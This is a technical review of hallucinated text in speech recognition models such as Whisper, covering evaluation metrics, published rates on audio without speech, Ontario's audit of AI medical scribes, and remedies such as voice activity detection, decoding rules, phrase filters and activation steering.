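The phonetic score converts both texts to a rough spelling of their sounds and averages three measures of how far apart the spellings are. The morphological score combines differences in sentence structure (40%) with errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation (60%).

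The semantic score measures changes in meaning. A quarter of it comes from comparing stretches of one to three words, and the rest from comparing whole sentences. For part of the sentence comparison, a language model classifies how the two texts are related. Their similarity keeps its full value if one follows from the other, is halved if the relation is neutral and drops to zero if they contradict each other.

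These examples, scored out of 100, show what the method does well and badly. The first two outputs come from Microsoft's Phi-4 speech model, and GPT-4o wrote the others to test the scores.

| Reference | Output | WER | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can not rotate my neck | I can rotate my neck | 17% | 3 | 61 |
| I feel lightheaded | I feel light headed | 67% | 23 | 9 |
| He painted the fence | He destroyed the fence | 25% | 8 | 66 |
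| They are playing chess outside | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | 60% | 19 | 29 |

The semantic score catches the missing "not", which reverses the patient's meaning but counts as only one error in WER. It also correctly treats "light headed" as harmless.

The scores work less well for invented text. "With magical stones" is the only invention in the table, yet its semantic score is less than half that of "destroyed", probably because the extra words leave the rest of the sentence intact. Its lexical score is lower than that of the harmless "light headed". A developer therefore can't find invented text just by looking for high scores on either measure.

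Koudounas and colleagues checked the method on 1,050 pairs of sentences that GPT-4o wrote to contain particular types of error. The types mostly formed separate groups when the researchers plotted the scores. This shows that the formulas respond to the errors they were designed for, but the pairs were designed to keep the types separate, and real transcripts often contain a mix.

The researchers then tested 12 models on ten datasets of English speech. These are some of the averages:

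| Model | WER | Lexical | Phonetic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 6.2 | 17.9 | 14.4 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 12.5% | 5.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.8% | 5.2 | 16.3 | 12.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.2% | 6.7 | 17.8 | 14.7 |
| NVIDIA Canary | 14.3% | 5.4 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| HuBERT | 40.9% | 14.6 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| SALMONN | 99.9% | 13.6 | 27.9 | 23.2 |

Phi-4 had the lowest WER of the 12 models but wasn't the best on any of the four scores. Whisper and Canary had almost the same WER, but Whisper had a worse lexical score and a slightly better semantic score.

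SALMONN did better than HuBERT on all four scores, but its WER was more than twice as high. A likely reason is that some of SALMONN's transcripts were far too long. WER has no upper limit, so a few transcripts of hundreds of words can dominate the average, whereas the lexical score has a maximum for each clip. This maximum makes the scores more stable, but it can also make them understate looping.

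Koudounas and colleagues argue that separate scores matter most when transcripts are poor. For transcripts with a WER of about 10%, the lexical and semantic scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so they gave much the same information. At a WER of about 90%, the correlation was −0.45. This is good evidence that a single number describes bad transcripts poorly, though it doesn't show that these scores predict harm to users.

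SHALLOW was designed for English, and its weights reflect its designers' view of which errors matter most. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) adapts SHALLOW's semantic score to several languages by replacing the English models with multilingual ones. All ten of SHALLOW's datasets contain speech, so its published results don't cover silence or non-speech noise such as the hum of a fridge.

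### A language model as the judge

Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify the errors of 20 speech recognition models: ten versions of Whisper, four smaller models derived from it, two versions of Meta's SeamlessM4T, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechLLM. They took 1,000 random clips from the test portion of each dataset and gave GPT-4o mini the reference transcript and the model's output for each clip. GPT-4o mini labelled each pair as a hallucination, another error or no error. The hallucination rate is the share of clips labelled as hallucinations.

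A second prompt used finer categories, including phonetic errors and repetitive nonsense. The two prompts gave broadly consistent results, which suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of prompt. But both prompts used the same language model, which could make the same mistake with each.

To check GPT-4o mini against people, the researchers collected 500 outputs. Two people from a pool of 20 labelled each one. The study reports these levels of "raw agreement", which normally means the share of cases with the same label:

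| Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.71 |
| A person and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| A person and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |
| A person and an earlier automatic rule | 0.00 |

The earlier rule, from Frieske and Shi, combines thresholds for WER, similarity of meaning and fluency. Atwany and colleagues conclude that a language model is much closer to human judgement. The table supports this, but people disagreed with each other fairly often, and the two language models agreed with each other more than either did with a person. The models may share tendencies that people don't have, so Gemini is a weak check on GPT-4o mini's labels.

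The zero is also strange, because if the figures are shares of identical labels, the rule and the person gave different labels to every output. The study may instead have used a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, in which case 0.60 is a better result than it appears.

A more important limitation is that the check used only transcripts with a WER above 60%, along with 50 artificial hallucinations made by shuffling outputs between clips. Most of these transcripts were therefore badly wrong, so the check provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o mini can find one invented sentence in an otherwise good transcript, which is the kind of hallucination that WER is least likely to reveal.

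GPT-4o mini also had no access to the audio. In one example that the study counts as a hallucination missed by the earlier rule, a speaker's words "probably i i had asthma" were transcribed as "What about Erasmus?". "Erasmus" sounds like "had asthma", so this could just as well be a mishearing.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overestimate a low hallucination rate. Suppose 1% of clips contain invented text, and the judge finds all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other clips. It will report about 3%, three times the true rate. The study's Whisper models had rates between 0.1% and 1.7% on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, so most of the differences between them amount to a few clips and may reflect the judge's mistakes.

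#### Results by design and size

Atwany and colleagues published results for 17 of the models. The table below averages those results over the ten datasets of unaltered speech other than LibriSpeech. The last column is the hallucination rate divided by WER.

| Model | WER | Hallucination rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.29 |
| HuBERT large | 30.4% | 10.3% | 0.34 |
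| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 19.6% | 7.6% | 0.39 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0.40 |
| SpeechLLM | 54.4% | 26.3% | 0.48 |
| Whisper tiny | 46.6% | 26.6% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.4% | 17.5% | 0.66 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 36.7% | 25.4% | 0.69 |

The study concludes that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which have an encoder but no text-writing decoder, are less prone to hallucinate relative to their other errors, and their ratios of hallucination rate to WER are consistent with this. But both models hallucinated more often than Whisper large-v3, and users experience that absolute rate, not the ratio. A model can also lower its ratio just by misspelling more words, since that raises WER without adding hallucinations.

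HuBERT's hallucinations are also probably a different kind of error from Whisper's. On recordings with noise computed to make models fail, GPT-4o mini classed all of HuBERT's outputs as hallucinations, and HuBERT's WER was 110%. Because HuBERT labels the sound frame by frame, it is more likely to have written garbled words there than fluent sentences. If so, the "hallucination" label covers both obvious nonsense and plausible text that readers wouldn't recognize as wrong.

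Larger Whisper models hallucinated less, but doubling the size from medium to large-v3 brought little improvement. The hallucination rate was 26.6% for tiny, which has 39 million parameters, 8.4% for medium and 7.6% for large-v3. Large-v3 was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The researchers also made small changes to ordinary recordings, altering the speed by up to 10%, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones or adding quiet white noise. For Whisper and SeamlessM4T, changes in pitch and speed raised both WER and the hallucination rate by about 242%, while white noise raised them by about 142%. The hallucination rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose by 50%. These are relative increases, so a model that starts with few errors can have a large increase and still make fewer errors than other models.

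### Distance from a reference dataset

Atwany and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate more on datasets that differ more from LibriSpeech. They measured the difference with a formula based on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input:

distance = (1/L) × Σ ‖mean of source activations in layer l − mean of target activations in layer l‖²

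The source is LibriSpeech and the target is another dataset. For each layer, the formula computes the squared distance between the average activations on the two datasets. It then averages these squared distances over all L layers.

The study calls this measure central moment discrepancy. The full version of that measure also compares how widely the activations spread around their average, but the study's published formula compares only the averages. A dataset of half very quiet and half very loud recordings could therefore have a distance of zero from a dataset of only medium-volume recordings.

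For each model, the researchers compared this distance with the increase in error from LibriSpeech to the target dataset:

increase in hallucination rate = rate on target − rate on LibriSpeech

The reported correlation between distance and the increase in hallucination rate is 0.91, slightly stronger than the correlation for WER. Recordings of simulated air traffic control are treated as an outlier for WER because models write "23" where the reference has "two three".

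Each point in this comparison is a whole dataset, so the sample size is ten, despite the thousands of clips. With ten datasets, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.98. This interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the datasets are a random sample of all possible datasets, which they aren't. The relationship looks similar for the other models, but this adds less support than it seems to, because every model was tested on the same datasets.

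The result is good evidence that models invent text more often as recordings get less like clean audiobooks, but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause, because meetings and phone recordings made around the home are harder to hear as well as less like LibriSpeech. Retraining the model without one type of recording, as Keren and colleagues did for Omnilingual ASR, would test the effect of unfamiliarity more directly.

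This measure differs from effective robustness, which compares a model's score with the score predicted from other models' scores. A model whose error increases only slightly can still have low effective robustness if error increases even less for most models with a similar LibriSpeech score.

### Why rates for the same model range from 21% to nearly 100%

Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech differ so much that they can seem to contradict each other.

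| Recordings | Study | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, city noises | Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| UrbanSound8K | Aparin and colleagues | Clips that passed a two-part filter | 96.0% |
| UrbanSound8K | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after a no-speech filter | 76.1% |
| WHAM!, background noise | Aparin and colleagues | Clips that passed a two-part filter | 92.0% |
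| FSD50K, varied sounds, speech and music removed | Aparin and colleagues | Clips that passed a two-part filter | 73.6% |
| FSD50K, speech, voices and music removed | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after a no-speech filter | 21.4% |
| ESC-50, environmental sounds | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after a no-speech filter | 44.3% |
| AudioSet sounds, generated noise and silence | Barański and colleagues | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

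The three results for UrbanSound8K come from the same model and collection, so the sounds can't explain the gap between 76% and almost 100%. Filtering probably explains much of it. Aparin and colleagues used Whisper's default rule, which keeps text that the model is confident in. The procedure Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe discards any clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6. If Whisper gives a clip a no-speech probability of 0.8 but confidently writes "thank you", the clip counts as a hallucination in the first study and a correct rejection in the second.

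The rate also depends on the type of sound. With the same filter, it ranges from 74% to 96% in Aparin and colleagues' results and from 21% to 76% in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's. Clip length also affects the rate. Barański and colleagues found a rate of about 12% for 10-second sounds and 62% for 30-second ones.

Aparin and colleagues found the often-quoted rate of 86.9% by pooling UrbanSound8K, WHAM! and FSD50K, so its exact value depends on how many clips each collection contributed. For this figure, they used the version of FSD50K that still includes clips labelled as speech or music. Some of the text produced for those clips may be correct, but the clips make up only about 4% of the total, so they can't have changed the rate much.

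The lowest figure, 21.35% on FSD50K, is the least certain. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report it for both Whisper small and large-v3, although the two models' rates on the other collections are far apart, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the recordings. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper small had a lower hallucination rate than large-v3 on UrbanSound8K (67% against 96%) but a higher one on the full FSD50K collection (82% against 75%). A claim that one model hallucinates less than another is therefore useful only with details of the recordings, clip lengths, software settings and definition of hallucination used.

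### Test suites and leaderboards

Some robustness tests start with clean recordings and distort them. Speech Robust Bench, a test suite from 2024, applies noise, echo, changes of speed and many other distortions, and measures how much each one raises WER. Because the speakers and words stay the same, testers can see which distortions cause errors. But a suite scored by WER has the same limitation as the comparison of recognisers A and B, and distorting speech doesn't test what a model does when nobody speaks.

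The March 2026 results of the Open ASR Leaderboard, run by Srivastav and colleagues, shared this problem because they covered only recordings of speech. Adding recordings without speech would take little work, since they need no transcription, but someone would have to check that they contain no speech.

Public test sets are less reliable when they are contaminated, either because a model trained on the test recordings or because its developers tuned it to similar recordings and to the benchmark's style of transcription. Lebryk and colleagues found that leading models reproduce mistakes in reference transcripts, which suggests that at least one of these has happened. Removing exact copies of test recordings from the training data would prevent only the first kind of contamination.

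Private test sets help with both, so Artificial Analysis gives half the weight in its 2026 benchmark to unpublished recordings. But testing a hosted service means sending the recordings to the company that runs it, so the set stays private only if the company doesn't keep or study them. Outsiders also can't check the reference transcripts for errors or see whether the speakers resemble their own users.

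A ranking based on a private test set can hide rare cases of invented text if it reports only word error rate (WER). Publishing the number of clips with invented text next to WER would solve this without revealing the recordings.

### How Ontario tested medical scribes

Organisations that buy speech recognition often run their own tests. Ontario's government did so before approving 20 vendors of AI scribes for doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the process with the Ministry of Health and two provincial health organisations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, clinical and technical staff from the ministry and Ontario Health did the testing. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the process and the test results in 2026.

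Nine of the 20 systems fabricated information. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) gives the example of a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned in the simulated conversation. The evaluators assessed finished medical notes, although *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* calls the exercise "transcription tests". AI scribes summarise as well as transcribe, so the nine failures are not a hallucination rate for speech recognition.

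The results also depend on how one groups the errors. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that 30% of the 20 vendors had incomplete documentation or omissions, yet 17 missed details about mental health. It also says that all 20 had at least one problem, whereas the Auditor General of Ontario, in the audit's summary, refers to inaccuracies in notes from most of them.

With only two simulated conversations per vendor, passing the test means little. Suppose every system has the same chance p of fabricating something in a note, independently each time. The chance of at least one fabrication in two notes is then 1 − (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 9/20, the share of vendors whose notes contained a fabrication, gives a p of about 26%. Even a system that fabricated something in a quarter of its notes would have a 56% chance of producing two notes without a fabrication. The 11 vendors with no fabrications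 may therefore have had better products, or they may have been lucky.

A longer test could also show where the errors come from if vendors had to supply the recogniser's transcript with each note. The conversations should include long pauses and background noise, because a fluent conversation between two actors lacks some of the conditions in which recognisers invent text.

The process had weaknesses besides accuracy. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted no outside audit report or security certification. Officials approved five vendors that hadn't supplied the required assessments of privacy and security risks. They also didn't fully evaluate whether the systems limited the risk of bias, so the process gives little indication of how well the systems work for patients with different accents. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply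 Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that the hallucinations got too much attention and that the biggest problem was relying on vendors' information without checking it.

The findings apply to products available up to the summer of 2025, and vendors have probably changed many of them since. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute pointed out that accuracy and bias can change as the software does, so a single test before purchase isn't enough. A buyer who keeps the test recordings can rerun them after each update, provided the vendor hasn't used them to tune the product.

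## Methods that reduce hallucinated text, and what they cost

Most methods for reducing hallucinated text make the software return no text more often. This is correct when the audio contains only noise, such as a humming fridge. The main drawback is a higher false-rejection rate, because the software also discards some real speech, such as someone speaking quietly beside the fridge. These methods can also raise the WER on the speech that the software keeps.

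### Removing silence and noise before recognition

With voice activity detection (VAD), the software sends the recogniser only the parts of a recording that contain speech. The detector is usually much smaller than the recogniser. It assigns a probability of speech to each short slice of audio, typically a few hundredths of a second, and the software keeps the stretches where this probability exceeds a threshold. The software usually also joins stretches separated by brief pauses and adds a margin at each end, to avoid cutting off words.

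Barański and colleagues compared two detectors with several other remedies for Whisper large-v3. They again took speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, added other sounds lasting up to 30 seconds, and counted the transcripts that contained a loop or a phrase from their list of common hallucinations.

| Remedy | Transcripts with a loop or listed phrase | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
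| Skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases afterwards | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD, then removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Without any remedy, WER was above 100% although only about a fifth of the transcripts were faulty, probably because some loops of repeated text were very long. Silero VAD, a small neural network that detects speech, prevented nearly all the faults, while WebRTC VAD, an older and simpler detector, prevented fewer than half. Noise-reduction software did not reduce invented text.

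Whisper made no errors on the speech alone, so the 8.0% that remained with Silero VAD must come from leftover noise or from speech that the detector removed, but the test can't separate the two.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested large-v3 with WhisperX, a package that runs VAD before Whisper. Averaged over three collections of sounds without speech, the hallucination rate (the share of clips with text left after filtering) fell from 47.2% to 5.2%. On LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, the package rejected no speech clips. WER fell from 4.1% to 2.7% on the clean recordings and from 5.9% to 4.7% on the harder ones.

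Clear audiobooks are easy for a voice activity detector (VAD), however. A VAD can miss whispering or a weak voice, and it can mistake a background television for the speaker. A false-rejection rate that counts only whole clips leaves out words cut off at the edge of a clip, which appear only as deletions in the WER. A VAD also can't stop Whisper from inventing text while someone is talking.

### Whisper's decoding rules

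OpenAI's own software for Whisper includes rules for rejecting or retrying a transcript. It first decodes each 30-second window at temperature 0, which means that it doesn't choose tokens at random. It tries again at a higher temperature if the result fails either of two tests:

1. The average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which means that the model had little confidence in the text.
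2. The text's compression ratio is above 2.4. This is its original size divided by its size after compression with gzip, a common program for shrinking files.

The second test detects loops, because repeated text compresses very well. If Whisper writes "and peanut butter" 20 times, the text is about 360 characters long, but gzip stores the phrase once with an instruction to repeat it, so the compression ratio is far above 2.4.

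A retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1.0. If the model gives a token probability p, the software now picks it with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the model gives "butter" 80% and "batter" 20%. At a temperature of 0.2 the software picks "butter" 99.9% of the time, and at 1.0 it does so 80% of the time. More randomness can break a loop, but it can also introduce new mistakes.

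Invented text such as "Thank you for watching" or a fluent sentence about a mixing bowl passes both tests if the model assigns it a high probability. The retry rules therefore work better against loops and garbled text than against plausible inventions.

Whisper discards a window as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the text also falls below the same confidence limit, because OpenAI found that the no-speech probability alone wasn't reliable enough. The software also gives the decoder the previous window's text, but only if the temperature is below 0.5, and it requires the first timestamp to fall within the first second so that Whisper doesn't skip the opening words.

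In 2022 OpenAI added these rules one at a time and measured WER on seven sets of long recordings. The table shows the average WER and the results for two of the sets, *Late Show* clips and interviews with African American speakers.

| Rules in use | Average | *Late Show* | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token only | 11.0% | 5.2% | 22.0% |
| Plus five candidate transcripts | 10.6% | 5.7% | 20.0% |
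| Plus retries | 10.6% | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| Plus the no-speech rule | 10.2% | 4.6% | 19.4% |
| Plus the previous window's text | 10.0% | 6.2% | 18.1% |
| Plus the limit on the first timestamp | 10.0% | 5.3% | 19.1% |

Together the rules removed about one error in eleven, but they didn't help on every dataset. For example, adding the previous window's text lowered WER on the interviews but raised it by a third on the *Late Show* clips.

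The results with and without retries are identical on all seven sets. Either the retries made almost no difference or one row is a copy of the other, so this experiment provides no evidence that retrying helps. The sets also consist mainly of speech, and the experiment measured WER, so it can't show how much invented text the rules prevent during silence.

OpenAI later added a setting that skips silences longer than a chosen length. In one test by Barański and colleagues, it lowered the share of transcripts with a loop or listed phrase from 19.5% to 17.8% with the length set to one second, and to 14.7% with it set to 20 seconds. The setting worked best when it skipped only the longest silences, which suggests that skipping short pauses causes problems of its own. In their comparison of remedies, the 20-second setting cut WER from 104.8% to 39.8%, probably by stopping some of the longest loops,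 but most of the faulty transcripts remained.

People who run Whisper with other software may not have these rules. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, offers none of the thresholds for silence, confidence and compression, and no control over the use of earlier text. A developer who moves Whisper to such a program to save money can get more invented text.

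### Deleting known phrases afterwards

Because Whisper invents the same phrases so often, software can search for them in the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues call their list for this purpose the "bag of hallucinations". They started with everything that Whisper had written for sounds without speech and kept a phrase if it met two conditions:

1. Whisper had produced it more than four times.
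2. A simple language model gave it a log-probability below −10, which means that it is unusual in ordinary English.

The second condition protects phrases that people often say. "Thanks for watching" scores −13.3 and the Amara subtitling credit −31.1, so both are in the bag. "Thank you" scores −9.2 and is left out, although it was the most common hallucination. Eleven of the 15 most common outputs are left out because they are too common in real speech, so the filter doesn't remove them, even though they account for 39% of all hallucinations.

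The software first reduces each loop to one copy, then deletes every listed phrase in a single pass. It can also check a phrase by using a second model to match the phrase's sounds to the audio. If the match is poor, or the sounds would have to be implausibly short or long, the phrase is more likely to be hallucinated. This check reduces wrongful deletions but requires the audio and more computation.

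Loop removal and the filter together cut WER from 104.8% to 17.1% in the comparison above. The fault rate of 0.0% overstates the improvement because it counts only loops and listed phrases, which are what the software deletes. WER is the fairer measure because it includes the other errors that remained.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got much weaker results from a phrase filter. It reduced the hallucination rate from 44.3% to 38.8% on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and from 76.1% to 75.4% on UrbanSound8K. But they made their own list of 11 phrases, compared with 294 in the published bag, and deleted only exact matches. Their test shows that a short list transfers badly to new sounds, and is weaker evidence about the original filter.

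A filter with a longer list can also delete correct transcripts. About a fifth of Whisper's transcripts of speech matched an entry in the long list that Zolkepli used. He concludes that phrase filters work only after another method has established that nobody is speaking.

The right list of phrases to delete also depends on the use. A clinic can safely delete "subtitles by" from records of medical consultations, where it doesn't belong, but a company that captions videos can't safely delete "thanks for watching", because people in the videos say it.

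### Training on audio without speech

Developers can instead train a model on wordless audio paired with empty transcripts, so that it learns to write nothing when there are no words. Ordinary speech datasets contain little such audio because their makers cut recordings into stretches of speech. Zolkepli found loops or text over wordless audio in 54.7% of AudioSet's YouTube clips, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech.

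NVIDIA has used this method since the first Canary model. Puvvada and colleagues trained that model on data that included 300 hours of wordless AudioSet recordings, which they treated as a separate language when setting how often to sample each kind of data. For its successor, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, added 36,000 hours of wordless audio, about 2% of the training data. This audio came from material that NVIDIA's filters had rejected from Granary, its speech dataset. They added it partly because Whisper had generated many of their transcripts and they feared that Canary would learn Whisper's hallucinations.

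Sekoyan and colleagues also gave each wordless clip a random combination of input and output languages. This teaches the model that an empty transcript can follow any language setting, which Whisper's training format did not teach.

Training a model on audio without words doesn't stop it from inventing text when it transcribes speech. The first Canary model was trained on such audio and still invented text in a third of the difficult earnings-call clips in *HALAS*.

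#### Models that become too quiet

A model can learn to return blank transcripts too often. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper turbo that the company Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay, with wordless audio in the training data. It produced words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo model. But when a synthetic voice spoke one of Whisper's stock phrases, the fine-tuned model recognised the phrase only 41% of the time, compared with 68% for turbo. It also returned blank transcripts for 58% of clips containing a repeated word or phrase.

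He blames the use of wordless audio in training. The model's specialisation in Malay is another possible cause, since the stock phrases were in 83 languages and the fine-tuned model had become almost useless in most languages other than Malay and English.

His paired experiments with large-v3, in which only one model of each pair also trained on synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, provide better evidence. These are the results for two sizes of adapter, the small set of added weights that he trained:

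| Version of large-v3 | Wordless clips with words | Spoken phrases recognised | English WER | Error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Medium adapter, without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Medium adapter, with the phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Large adapter, without the phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Large adapter, with the phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

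The last column is an average character error rate. Zolkepli considers the medium adapter with the phrases the best version. It also produced words for only one of the 42 clips of room tone, compared with 26 for the original.

These are the only two of his 33 pairs in which the model without the phrases hallucinated less, and in both it had also lost much of its ability to recognise speech, so developers who compared only hallucination rates would have chosen the worst model in the table.

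The usual training statistics would also have been misleading. Models trained without the phrases generally finished with a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training transcripts, because more of their transcripts were empty and therefore easy to predict.

Every fine-tuned model did worse than the original across the 58 languages, even when its English WER hardly changed. The phrase test also favours models trained on the phrases, because the training and test recordings came from the same speech synthesisers. These models have not been shown to recognise real people's speech equally well.

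Retraining fewer weights may do less damage. When Wang and colleagues retrained only three sets of attention heads for Calm-Whisper, WER on English audiobooks stayed almost the same, but they did not report results for other languages.

### Learning from a model that gets clean audio

In *Listen Like a Teacher*, a Sony paper for the AAAI-26 conference, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) modified Whisper small in two stages to handle noisy speech better.

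The first stage gives the decoder information from all the encoder layers, whereas Whisper normally passes on only the last layer's output. Tripathi and colleagues compared the 12 layers and found that layers 1 to 6 produced similar outputs, as did layers 7 to 11, while layer 12 differed from both groups. They averaged the outputs within each group and added an attention mechanism that weights the two averages and layer 12's output at every moment, then combines the result with the last layer's output. With noisy speech, the mechanism gave most weight to layers 1 to 6, 0.586 on average.

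In the second stage, a "teacher" model processes clean speech while a "student" processes the same speech with noise. Training minimises a sum of four losses:

total loss = 0.8 × encoder loss + decoder loss + attention loss + transcript loss

The encoder and decoder losses are smaller when the two models' final internal activations point in similar directions. The attention loss is smaller when their decoders draw on the same parts of the audio, and the transcript loss is smaller when the student predicts the right words. One percent of the student's training clips contained only noise and had empty transcripts.

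These are WERs for English audiobooks with added noise. At −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

| Version of Whisper small | −10 dB | 0 dB | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy speech | 39.6% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| With the first stage | 29.7% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| With both stages | 26.4% | 5.7% | 3.2% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were smaller in French, Hindi and Arabic. The original model is a poor baseline for those languages. Its WER on clean French was 110%, which is so high for a language with plenty of training data that the test settings were probably wrong. One table in the paper also has the fine-tuned model's English results in the Arabic row.

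The first stage appears to produce most of the improvement. On very noisy Hindi speech, the teacher's guidance alone lowered WER only from 42.8% to 42.5%. The first stage alone lowered it to 40.7%, and the two together lowered it to 38.1%. The first stage made transcription about 8% slower and raised memory use from 1.5 to 2.6 gigabytes.

The paper claims a reduction in hallucinations but measures WER and SeMaScore, which rates how close a transcript is in meaning to the reference. Both can improve simply because the model gets fewer spoken words wrong. All the test clips contained speech, so the results don't show what the model writes when the audio contains only noise. The method is better described as a way to improve speech recognition in noise, though it may also reduce invented text.

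### Changing the encoder's activations

Two methods published in 2026 alter Whisper's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Both are meant to make Whisper's no-speech filter reject more wordless audio, so they need software that applies such a filter.

Aparin and colleagues worked on the encoder. Large-v3's encoder describes each moment with 1,280 numbers, and any one of them may relate to several features of the sound. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites them as a longer list in which most entries are zero. The hope is that each entry then corresponds to a single feature. With h for the original activations and z for the longer list, the calculation is:

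z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first line produces the list, and the second converts it back into an approximation of the original activations. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned during training, and σ sets all but the largest entries to zero. For large-v3, the list has 10,240 entries, of which 50 are non-zero at any moment.

To choose which entries to change, Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which wordless clips would get past Whisper's filter. They took the ten entries with the greatest influence on its prediction and changed each one as follows:

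zⱼ′ = zⱼ + α × sⱼ × z̄ⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the entry's average value and α sets the strength. The sign sⱼ is −1 if a high value makes invented text more likely and +1 if it makes it less likely. If an entry averages 0.4 and α is 5, the method raises or lowers it by 2. The autoencoder then converts the altered list back into activations, and Whisper continues from there.

| Large-v3 | Wordless clips with text | English WER, clean | English WER, harder | Chinese character error rate |
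|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Last layer altered | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Layers 26 and 32 altered | 27.3% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 59.9% |

The main result, a fall in the rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, comes from altering two layers. Altering only the last one is almost as effective and does much less harm to English transcripts, so it looks like the better choice. Adding a single correction directly to the 1,280 numbers, without an autoencoder, lowered the rate only to 82.4%.

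The loss of accuracy on Chinese, which tests on English alone would not have revealed, makes the method unsuitable for multilingual use in its present form. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder reconstructs Chinese speech badly because it was not trained on it. Their results support this explanation, since Chinese error rates rose even when they ran activations through the autoencoder without changing any entries. An autoencoder trained on more languages might solve the problem.

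### Removing directions from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered the decoder instead. They ran Whisper on 1,200 environmental sounds and divided the clips into those for which it invented text and those that it correctly rejected. They paired clips from the two groups and subtracted the decoder's activations for one from those for the other. They stacked these differences in a matrix Δ and applied a standard method called singular value decomposition:

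Δ = UΣVᵀ

The first rows of Vᵀ are the directions along which the paired clips differ most. The researchers kept the first r of them as a matrix B. While Whisper runs, they replace the activations h at one decoder layer with:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The method measures how far h extends in each chosen direction and subtracts a fraction α of that component. For example, if h is (3, 4) and B is the single direction (1, 0), the result is (0, 4) with α = 1 and (0.75, 4) with α = 0.75. For large-v3, the method removed four directions out of 1,280 at layer 28 of 32, with α = 1.

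Removing the directions for all audio caused Whisper to reject a lot of speech, so the researchers added a gate. Whisper first decodes the clip normally. If the no-speech probability is below 0.05, the software keeps the transcript. Otherwise, Whisper decodes the clip again with the directions removed, and the software discards the clip if the new no-speech probability is above 0.6.

| Large-v3 | Original | All clips altered | Gated |
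|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, hallucination rate | 44.3% | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| UrbanSound8K, hallucination rate | 76.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| FSD50K, hallucination rate | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Clean audiobooks, speech clips rejected | 0.04% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Harder audiobooks, speech clips rejected | 0% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Clean audiobooks, WER | 4.1% | 13.0% | 6.2% |
| Harder audiobooks, WER | 5.9% | 13.1% | 6.6% |

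The hallucination rate, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, fell from 31.31% to 2.44% without the gate and to 3.74% with it. The directions came only from ESC-50 but also reduced hallucinations on the other two collections, so they are not specific to the sounds in the calibration clips.

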